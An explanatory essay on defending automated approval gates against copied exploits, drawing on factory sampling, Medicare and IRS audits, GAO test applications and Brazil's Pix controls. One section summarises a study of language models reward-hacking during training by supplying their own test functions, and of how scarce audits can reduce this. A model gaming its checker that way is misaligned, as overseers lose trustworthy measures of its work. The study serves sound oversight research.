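The 1% figure is an upper limit on the share of wrongful approvals, not a likely value, and a small exploit can easily stay below it. If someone sends ten copies of an exploit a day, 300 audits that catch 80% of the bad approvals they examine have a 79% chance of finding none, while losses through the gate reach $3.65 million a year. The sample also covers only past approvals, so it gives no protection against an exploit that someone discovers tomorrow.

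### Dodge's sampling plan

Factories faced a similar choice between checking everything and checking a sample. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan that switches between the two:

1. Inspect every item until a set number in a row, *n*, have no defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of the items, chosen at random.
3. As soon as an inspected item is defective, go back to inspecting every item.

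Inspectors replace the defective items they find. If a share *w* of items is defective to begin with, the share that remains defective after inspection is on average

*w* × (1 − *f*)(1 − *w*)ⁿ / [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *w*)ⁿ]

With runs of 1,000 defect-free items and a 1% sample, the long-run average share of defective items that get through never exceeds 0.26%, however bad production becomes, because more defects lead to more inspection.

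| Defective before inspection | Share of items inspected | Defective after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.097% |
| 0.36% | 27% | 0.26% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 0.004% |

A gate could use the same plan, but Dodge's inspector knows the result before the next item leaves the factory. If audits take five days, the gate approves more than 50,000 submissions before anyone can act on a bad result. During full inspection, the operator would also have to hold every approval until its audit ended and carry out 10,000 audits a day instead of 100.

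Even if audits are instant and perfect, the guarantee may not hold for copied exploits, because Dodge assumed that defects occur independently and at a steady rate. The plan would still work very well if the exploiter at the invented gate kept sending 500 copies a day. About 100 copies would pass before an audit caught one, and full inspection would then continue until the attack ended, because a run of 1,000 clean approvals would be almost impossible before then.

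An exploiter who notices that his claims have started to fail can stop until the gate returns to sampling, then send another hundred copies. The gate returns to sampling after 1,000 honest submissions, which arrive in under two and a half hours. He gets about 330 copies a day through this way, or 3.2% of all approvals, twelve times the supposed maximum. Gerald Lieberman worked out the worst case in 1953. If every item is defective during sampling and none is during full inspection, 99 defective items get through in every 1,100, or 9%.

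An exploiter can repeat the attack if the audit plan only increases inspection, because the flaw in the gate remains. In a factory, an engineer would look for the faulty machine. At a gate, staff should stop automated approvals for the whole class of cases once they confirm the first copy, and a run of clean cases should not be enough to restart them.

### Medicare's annual sample

Medicare has measured its error rate by random review since 1996, at first with about 6,000 claims a year. CMS now samples about 37,500 claims for each reporting period, enough to also estimate error rates for individual contractors and types of service. A separate contractor compares each claim with the provider's medical records and Medicare's rules. If the provider doesn't send records, the payment counts as improper, and CMS may recover it.

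Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026) gives the latest estimate: 7.32% of payments, or $33.96 billion, were improper in fiscal year 2026. The year before, the estimate was 6.55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 7.2% according to CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data*. If the new estimate has a similar margin of error, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, so the rise may not be real. The fall from 12.09% in 2015 is far too large for chance to explain.

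This rate counts payments that broke Medicare's rules for any reason, so CMS stresses that it is not a fraud rate. In CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025), eight of the ten leading causes of error at nursing facilities were types of insufficient documentation, such as a missing order. CMS also warns there that reviewers may have missed fraud in payments they classed as correct. The rate therefore includes payments to honest providers who lost a form, and may leave out payments to fraudsters with convincing false records. The Minnesota providers who used ChatGPT to write service notes were preparing for this kind of records review.

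In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, found that Medicare ranks its own weaknesses by the chance that payments will be improper, not the chance of fraud, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Changes to CMS Medicare Fraud Risk Process* (2026). Officials could not tell the auditors how many of the weaknesses involved fraud.

The annual rate also comes too late to warn of an ongoing exploit. The 2026 figure covers claims from July 2024 to June 2025, so it appeared 16 to 28 months after the claims. Reviewers learn about individual claims sooner, but an operator who waited for the yearly total would learn of the invented gate's 60-day exploit long after it had ended.

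### Random audits of tax returns

The IRS uses random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to learn which returns its selection methods should have picked. Between 2001 and 2004, its National Research Program selected about 46,000 returns at random, with extra high-income returns so that the agency could draw conclusions about that group (Accounting Today, *National Research Program provides tax gap measure*). The IRS then moved to smaller annual samples. It planned to examine about 13,000 returns for 2006 and similar numbers for later years, and to combine three years at a time to update its estimates annually (Accounting Today, *IRS to kick off compliance study*).

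GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports the resulting estimate for 2014 to 2016: taxpayers paid 85% of what they owed on time, which left $496 billion a year unpaid. Most of the unpaid money came from people who reported less tax than they owed. Random audits supply only part of this estimate. The IRS has also piloted an AI method for choosing the sample, but GAO found that the IRS had not documented key parts of the method.

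Analysts need that documentation because they use each return's chance of selection to weight the results. If the model gave some returns no chance of selection, the audits would miss the same problems the model misses.

### Whether audits deter fraud

Audits may also deter people from attempting wrongful approvals. Some of the best evidence comes from Brazil, where the federal government began in 2003 to audit how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with others facing their first audit. Because the lottery decided which were audited, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Corruption was 8% lower in the municipalities that had been audited before, and an audit made later legal action against corrupt officials about 20% more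 likely.

Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, studied how municipalities responded to the threat of an audit. The government told a random group of them that their chance of an audit in the coming year had risen by about 20 percentage points. The share of that group's purchasing procedures with irregularities fell by about 15 percentage points, but the threat had no detectable effect on the quality of health services or on compliance with the rules of a cash benefit programme.

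Brazilian mayors are identifiable and can lose their office and career, and the audit risk in that experiment was far higher than at the invented gate. Someone who makes one false $1,000 claim at the gate has a 0.8% chance of being caught. If he has to return the refund when caught, the fine would also need to exceed about $124,000 to make the claim unprofitable on average. A person who makes 100 false claims in his own name has a 55% chance that auditors recognise at least one. But the fine still has to be collected, and the Australian tax office recovered little of the money lost in the GST fraud, even though the claimants were known.

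When a fraudster uses a stolen identity, the penalty for a failed audit falls on the wrong person or on nobody. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) describes a similar problem in the federal marketplace for subsidised health insurance. Some agents and brokers enrolled people or switched their plans without their knowledge to collect payments from insurers. Confirmed complaints more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. GAO also found that at least 160,000 applications for 2024 had changes that the consumers probably hadn't authorised. An auditor who writes to the consumer to check such an enrolment frightens a victim, and the broker who gained from it may never hear about the audit.

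Audits can still detect this fraud, because the victim can say that she never applied. To deter it, the operator has to trace each bad approval to a beneficiary it can punish. Brokers in the marketplace need a licence and a registration, so a broker with a run of bad audits could lose his livelihood. An exploiter at a refund gate who controls the customer names, bank accounts and email addresses has no such registration to lose.

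### Scarce checks on a model that cheats

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on how best to use a limited number of audits, or stronger checks, while training a language model. A model in training responds only to rewards. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each problem, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the model finds a way to satisfy a weak checker without solving the problem, training makes that trick more common too, much as an exploit spreads when people copy it.

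In one setup, the model Qwen3-4B trained for 40 steps, writing 16 programs for each of 16 problems at every step. It could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the weak checker would run. The strong check used the problem's real tests. A program earned 3.5 for passing the weak check and 0.5 if it ran but failed, while a cheat exposed by the strong check received −2.5. About 24% of the programs were cheats at the start, and the budget allowed strong checks on a third of those that passed the weak one.

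| Which passing programs received a strong check | Cheats in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual programs, chosen at random | 46% to 56% |
| All those for randomly chosen problems | 36% to 52% |
| All those for the problems with the fewest passes, first | close to 0% |

The order of the checks mattered because training compares each program with the others written for the same problem. By the paper's formula, a cheating program gives training a push of 3.75 towards cheating if it is the only one of 16 to pass, but 0.56 if it is one of 12 that pass. Checking the problems with the fewest passes first cancels the strongest pushes. This order also needed about half as many checks as random order, because fewer programs passed once cheating had fallen sharply.

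In the first five steps, 44% to 46% of the random audits on randomly ordered problems found a cheat. But with a third of passing programs audited, a cheat still earned an average reward of about 0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5 ≈ 1.5, three times the reward for an honest failure. This average leaves out the comparison between programs, but it shows why larger penalties can help.

A second setup, with number puzzles and a different small model, supports that explanation. Li and colleagues increased the penalty for a randomly caught cheat from −0.8 to −5.9 to make up for the 72% of passing answers that received no strong check. Cheating fell below 1%, but the resulting models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with the fewest-passes rule. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the added randomness. Choosing the right problems to check did not make up for a weak penalty.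 When a caught program in the first setup received only the reward for a failure, the cheating rate was 46% with checks on the problems with the fewest passes and 42% with checks on random problems.

In the programming setup, the fewest-passes rule failed when only 10% of passing programs received a strong check, but worked at 20%. The experiments used small models and short training runs, and treated the strong check as reliable.

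Nobody repaired the weak checker in any of these runs, so the audits could reduce cheating only by making it unrewarding. An operator who fixes the checker after the first catch needs far fewer audits. The experiment more closely resembles a gate whose operator fines people who are caught but doesn't fix the checker. Random audits at such a gate can expose thousands of copies without reducing their number.

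### Covert test applications

A random audit reveals only the bad approvals that auditors recognise. To estimate how many they miss, someone has to submit applications known to be bad and count how many the auditing staff or software catch.

GAO tests the health insurance marketplace with invented applicants. Its investigators behave as ordinary consumers would, for instance by phoning when the website tells them to. According to GAO, the false details in the 2024 tests included Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the marketplace approved subsidised coverage for all four fictitious applicants that year. In one case, according to The Washington Times, it approved an income based on documents that GAO had never sent.

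GAO submitted 20 test applications for 2025. The marketplace approved 19 and later cancelled one because the applicant had not supplied the requested documents. Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) reports that the other 18 were still covered in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month in subsidies. The marketplace's first decision therefore stopped 5% of the test applications, and all its checks up to September stopped 10%.

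The 20 applications were not a random sample of real fraud, and GAO warns against generalising the results to all enrollees. Even with a random sample, 20 tests are so few that a 10% result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The tests show that the marketplace accepted certain false applications, which is serious, but they do not show how common such applications are. Tests in 2014 to 2016 gave similar results, so the weakness had persisted for about a decade.

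The operator of the hypothetical gate already knows its sampling rate, so to estimate the 0.8% catch probability it needs to measure only how often auditors recognise a bad approval. It can do this by placing 50 test cases directly among the cases they audit. If they recognised 40, the estimated recognition rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. Sending 50 false claims through the whole process would be much less informative, because the 1% sample would probably include none of them.

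The auditors must not be able to tell test cases from real ones, or they will take more care over the tests. Each test case needs a plausible history, and someone outside the audit team has to keep a list of the tests so that staff can later cancel the payments and remove the tests from the error rate. The test cases should differ in how they deceive the gate. If all fifty were copies of one forged receipt, auditors who recognised the forgery could catch nearly all of them and auditors who didn't could miss nearly all of them, and either result would be little help in estimating how often they catch other exploits.

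## Combining the defences on a limited budget

Few operators can afford every defence at full strength, and the savings from two defences together rarely equal the sum of their separate savings. The table shows the results for the invented gate, where an exploiter sends 500 copies a day for 60 days, each a $1,000 refund claim for the same product. A limit depends on detection if it fails when the exploit goes unnoticed.

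| Defence | Wrongful approvals in 60 days | Depends on detection? | Delay for honest applicants | Review work | Extra honest submissions refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | | None | None | None |
| Two random checks out of ten | 18,700 | No | None | None | 20 a day |
| The same, with a fix five days after the first failure | 1,560 | Yes | None | An inquiry after each failure | Almost none, by assumption |
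| Secret check, replaced every ten days | 6,000 to 21,000 | No | None | A new check every ten days | Some |
| Three verifiers that must all accept | 30,000 or none (average 12,000) | No | None | Three checks per submission | 388 a day |
| Cap of 150 a day on the class | 8,300 | No | None | None | 29 a day during the attack |
| Breaker at 70 approvals a day | 65 | Yes | Up to five days for 200 people | One false trip a year | None |
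| Three-day hold on everything | 28,500 paid | Yes | Three days for everyone | None | None |
| Random audits of 1%, five days each | 2,625 | Yes | None | 100 audits a day | None |

The breaker's advantage over the other defences depends on all the copies falling into a class it counts. Suppose this is true of nine exploits in ten, and the breaker misses the tenth completely. The average is then 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 30,000 ≈ 3,060 wrongful approvals, which is worse than with audits alone. If the operator runs both, the audits limit the missed exploit to 2,625 wrongful approvals, and the average falls to about 320.

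### Adding defences one at a time

With audits alone, the gate grants 2,625 wrongful approvals. Adding a three-day hold lets staff cancel the last 1,500 of these, leaving 1,125.

Adding the cap of 150 approvals a day, with a token bucket to spread them over the day, limits the gate to about 139 copies a day. The gate still approves 125 copies on average before the auditors catch one, but this now takes 22 hours instead of six. It then approves about 694 more copies during the five-day audit, and the hold cancels the last 417.

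| Defences in place | Copies before the first catch | Copies during the audit | Cancelled | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 125 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,625 |
| Audits and hold | 125 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,125 |
| Audits, hold and cap | 125 | 694 | 417 | about 400 |

The cap reduces the number of copies approved during the audit, but it delays the first catch because the auditors need just as many copies to make it and fewer reach them each day. With faster audits, this delay can outweigh the cap's benefit. If an audit takes two and a half days, the auditors must catch a copy within half a day to finish before the three-day hold ends. In that half day, 250 copies pass without the cap and 69 with it, so the cap lowers the chance of a catch from 87% to 43%. This raises the average number of copies the gate pays from 17 to 72.

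The operator should still keep the cap, because it limits the loss if the auditors never recognise the exploit. The operator can make up for the delay by auditing 10% of approvals in any class that has reached its cap. This adds about 14 audits a day, only while the class is at the cap, and brings the first catch forward to about two hours. If audits take two and a half days, keeping the cap would then add almost no delay.

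### What each addition is worth

If the exploit appears once in ten years, audits alone leave an average loss of about $262,000 a year. Adding the hold to the audits saves $150,000 a year. But if the operator adds the cap first, the loss falls to $82,000 a year and the hold then saves only $42,000, so an operator who valued each defence separately would pay too much for the hold.

A three-day hold on every refund, like the Social Security Administration's blanket hold on telephone claims, costs more than it saves, because honest applicants lose about $1.5 million a year in interest. Holding only the refunds approved from a photograph alone would cut that loss to about $6,000 and save just as much against any exploit that relies on photograph-only approval.

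With audits in place, an attack lasts about six days, so the cap turns away only about 170 honest applicants per attack, or an average of 17 a year. A breaker needs little more than a counter and somebody to investigate false trips. An operator with little money should therefore install the cap and the breaker first and use its staff time for a small number of quick audits. Requiring three verifiers to agree is harder to justify because it causes 388 extra refusals a day.

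### Defences that help each other, and defences that overlap

The audit figures depend on what happens after auditors catch a bad refund. If they only reversed the refunds they had examined, a 1% sample would recover at most 240 of the 30,000 copies. The operator should therefore connect the audit to the breaker, so that one bad result automatically suspends the whole class.

With a hold, the breaker can still reverse recent approvals. Even a 12-hour hold would be long enough in the sudden attack, and a three-day hold would prevent nearly all the damage in the slower attack of 25 copies a day.

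Some defences interfere with each other. If the operator lowered the cap to 60 approvals a day and left the breaker at 70, the cap would always stop approvals before the breaker could trip. Reaching the cap should then count as a trip, or at least start an inquiry.

Other combinations add cost without protection, such as a second verifier that misses the same exploits as the first, or a second alarm that uses the same data. Two alarms that each miss one exploit in ten would both miss only one in a hundred if they failed independently. But if both count refunds by product, an exploiter can evade both by spreading claims over many products or by interrupting the supply of product data. A better second alarm would count refunds by bank account, using the bank's records.

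### A burst, a trickle and one large approval

So far we have assumed a steady attack of 500 copies a day. Different attacks call for different defences. Suppose one exploiter sends 5,000 copies within an hour, all for the same product. Another sends ten a day for a year, each for a different product. A third gets a single false refund of $5 million approved. The table gives the loss from each attack with only one defence in place.

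| Defence | Burst | Trickle | One large approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $3.65 million | $5 million |
| Cap of 150 approvals a day per product | $150,000 at most | $3.65 million | $5 million |
| Breaker at 70 approvals a day per product | $70,000 at most | $3.65 million | $5 million |
| Three-day hold, with no other detection | $5 million | $3.62 million | $5 million |
| Random audits of 1%, five days each | $5 million | $175,000 | $5 million |
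| Personal review above $20,000 | $5 million | $3.65 million | Nothing, if the reviewer recognises it |

The audits would select about 50 copies from the burst, but the results would arrive days after the money was gone. The breaker may also be slow. If it reads the approval log every ten minutes, 833 copies pass before it trips. A token bucket that the gate checks before each approval would let through only about 21 in that time, which is a good reason to use both the bucket and the breaker.

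The trickle adds too few claims to any one product to reach the cap or trip the breaker, so only the random audits can catch it. They catch the first copy after an average of 12 or 13 days, compared with about four months if the sample were 0.1%. Another 50 copies pass before the auditor finishes. The operator then has to suspend all claims that passed for the same reason, whatever the product.

Defences that count approvals won't stop a single $5 million refund, and a random audit has only a 1% chance of selecting it. Having a person review large claims before the money is released protects against this, and adds little extra work if such claims are rare. The exploiter may respond by splitting the $5 million into 250 claims of $20,000. A daily cap of 150 approvals would let through $3 million on the first day, but a $150,000 cap on the product's daily total would let through only seven claims,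 or $140,000.

### Brazil's Pix

Pix, the instant-payment network run by Brazil's central bank, combines most of these defences. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026), Pix carried 79.8 billion payments worth R$35.3 trillion in 2025, or about 219 million payments a day. Money arrives within seconds, so the defences have little time to work unless a bank holds the payment.

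Several limits protect individual customers. Under Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 142, de 23 de setembro de 2021* (2021), an account can send other people a total of R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. A customer can ask for a higher limit, but an online request takes at least 24 hours to take effect. The same delay applies to registering a payee who may receive more. The limit depends on these delays, because a thief with somebody's unlocked phone could otherwise raise it before emptying the account. Since November 2024, a device that the customer has not registered can send only R$200 per payment and R$1,000 a day.

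The next layer is a selective hold. A bank that suspects fraud can block an incoming payment for up to 72 hours, then must either return the money or release it. Banks could place these holds only on payments to individuals' accounts until September 2025, when the central bank extended them to companies' accounts. Since October 2025, banks must also reject payments to an account if they have a well-founded suspicion that it is involved in fraud, and they must tell the account's owner.

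If the money has already arrived, the victim can use a refund mechanism called MED. It recovered an average of 9.3% of the contested value in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). Some contested payments were probably legitimate, so the recovery rate for real fraud may be higher. The central bank blames the low figure on a rule that let banks block only the first account to receive the money, because fraudsters quickly emptied that account.

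A new version traces the money through later accounts. In the central bank's worked example, a victim loses R$1,000 and the fraudster's account is empty, so the old version would have recovered nothing. The new one finds R$200 in one accomplice's account, R$50 in another and the remaining R$750 in a third. TNOnline's *BC deve lançar versão 2.0 do Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2026) quotes the central bank as saying that the tracing has operated since 11 May 2026, so the 9.3% figure does not reflect it. Tracing cannot recover cash that somebody has withdrawn, as an economist points out in Exame's *Como funcionam as novas regras do Pix para devolver dinheiro?* (2026).

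Banks block the money first and then have up to seven days to decide whether the recipient took part in the fraud, so an honest shop that unknowingly sold goods to a fraudster may have to wait for its money. Dishonest customers have also abused the refund mechanism by falsely reporting payments to merchants as fraud and getting their money back. Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir golpes* (2026) reports that the time merchants have to dispute such a refund later rose from 30 days to 80, in September 2026. A refund mechanism is also an approval gate, so it needs its own protection against copied claims.

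It is harder to establish how many honest payments the banks block, partly because each bank applies its own criteria for suspicion. *Fórum Pix* (2026), a set of March slides from Banco Central do Brasil, gives no count and lists minimum criteria for suspicion as work for the second half of the year.

### The 2025 thefts and the new caps

In July 2025, attackers bypassed the customer limits by exploiting weaknesses in C&M Software, a company that connects financial institutions to the payment system. They took more than R$800 million (about $152 million) from at least eight institutions. The Paypers' *BTG Pactual suspends Pix following USD 18 million hacking attack* (2026) notes that this and later attacks targeted the connections between institutions, not individual account holders. A night-time limit on a customer's account does not stop a false order sent through the institution's own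 connection.

That September, the central bank capped Pix payments at R$15,000 each for institutions that connect through an outside technology provider and for payment institutions it had not yet authorised. The bank's settlement system automatically rejects anything larger, so an intruder who takes over a provider's software cannot remove the cap the way the hackers did in the prepaid card attacks.

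The cap limits each payment but not the total. Thieves would need more than 53,000 payments of R$15,000 to take R$800 million. That is only about one in 4,100 of the 219 million payments the network handles in a day, but it could be a conspicuous surge at a small institution. In December 2025 the central bank began offering institutions automatic warnings about unusual movements in the accounts they use to settle Pix payments, and a way to block those accounts manually. The warnings use the central bank's own records, so they should still work if an intruder has corrupted the institution's records. However, a theft of this kind can finish before anyone responds to a warning.

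The attacks have continued. Correio Braziliense's *Bancos em estado de alerta com aumento de invasões* (2026) cites a central bank figure of more than R$1.5 billion lost to hacking between July 2025 and June 2026. The C&M theft may account for over half of that. The total is only about 0.004% of the money that moved through Pix in 2025, so this is another case where an average makes a few very large losses look harmless.

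Folha de Pernambuco's *Incidentes cibernéticos no sistema financeiro batem recorde* (2026) reports that institutions notified the central bank of 99 cyber incidents in the first nine months of 2026, including 68 frauds. In all of 2025 there were 76, including 39 frauds. The central bank attributes part of the rise to better detection. These counts cover the whole financial system and omit the money lost in each incident, so they cannot show whether the caps reduced losses.

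### Who may change the settings

Anyone who can raise a cap, switch off a breaker or remove a verifier can undo the protection without finding a blind spot. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Estabilidade Financeira* (2025), which reviewed the 2025 incidents, found that criminal groups recruit employees of financial institutions and their suppliers. An operator should therefore assume that an exploiter may have inside help.

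Changes that tighten a gate can take effect at once, since a mistake causes a delay that staff can soon end. Changes that loosen it should wait, and someone other than the requester should receive a notice. The wait helps only if the recipient reads the notice before the change takes effect, so a 24-hour delay that begins on Friday evening may protect very little at a company whose staff return on Monday.

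Temporary increases should expire automatically. If a product recall requires 500 refunds a day, the operator can raise that product's cap from 150 to 500 for seven days. This adds at most 350 × 7 = 2,450 wrongful approvals, or $2.45 million, to the possible damage. Without an expiry date, the extra exposure continues until someone remembers to lower the cap.

Staff should be at least as cautious about removing a verifier as about raising a cap, because removing one may let through an exploit that previously failed. The software can enforce a minimum number of verifiers, so that nobody can choose just one, as KelpDAO did. It should also not start with a missing or zero value, a check that would have stopped the faulty Ronin upgrade. After each change, staff can send known bad submissions through the gate to check that it still rejects them.

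They also have to close the old route. Folha de Pernambuco reports that in one of the main Brazilian cases of 2026, criminals broke into a technology supplier and obtained the keys to a client institution's digital certificate. The institution had changed how it connected to the payment system, but nobody had deactivated the certificate, so the criminals could use it to send false orders that looked genuine. The central bank found a similar risk at other institutions and responded with temporary limits on operations and new certificates.

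According to the law firm Demarest, an institution that connects through a technology provider can exceed Brazil's R$15,000 cap only if the central bank has accredited the provider and the institution supplies a reasonable-assurance report, a formal type of audit opinion. SB24Horas, a regional news site, reports that the central bank extended the period for adapting to the provider rules from four months to eight but kept the cap in place until accreditation is complete, so institutions that are slow to prove their security stay under the limit.

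### When a defence is unavailable

An operator also has to decide whether the gate should stop or keep running when one of its defences fails. Suppose the breaker at the invented gate loses its data for a day. Stopping all approvals would delay 10,000 honest applicants by a day. If an attack is under way on 60 days in ten years, an outage on a random day has a 1.6% chance of coinciding with one. Keeping the gate running with no other defence would therefore cost about $8,000 on average (0.016 × $500,000). That is less than a dollar for each honest applicant spared the delay, so keeping it running may be reasonable.

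This argument fails if the exploiter can cause the outage. He will then attack while the defence is down, and the average cost is the full $500,000. The KelpDAO attackers disrupted some of the verifier's data sources in this way. A gate should therefore stop approving claims, or send them to a stricter route, whenever an applicant could have caused the failure or the possible loss is more than the operator can bear.

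As a middle course, the gate could lower each product's cap from 150 to 50 approvals a day while the breaker is down. This would limit the day's loss on the attacked product to about $46,000, and most customers claiming for other products would notice no change. If auditors fall behind, the gate could hold high-risk refunds until they have checked a sample from the same day. Audits are easy to neglect because the gate works normally without them, but delayed payments would make the backlog visible.

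Several Brazilian banks have responded to attacks by suspending Pix. According to The Paypers, Banco do Nordeste did so in January 2026 after an attack on a third-party provider, and BTG Pactual did so in March. DOL's *Banpará esclarece ataque cibernético e garante retomada do Pix* (2026) reports that the state bank Banpará promised in November that Pix would resume after a cyberattack. Each suspension shut out that bank's honest customers, but the rest of the network could keep operating.

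A backup route needs the same limits as the normal one, or an exploiter has a reason to make the normal one fail. Brazil's central bank applied this rule to TED, an older bank transfer system. Its *Informe STR 020/2025* (2025) bars institutions that connect through a technology provider from sending customer TED transfers of R$15,000 or more, even through the emergency internet channel.
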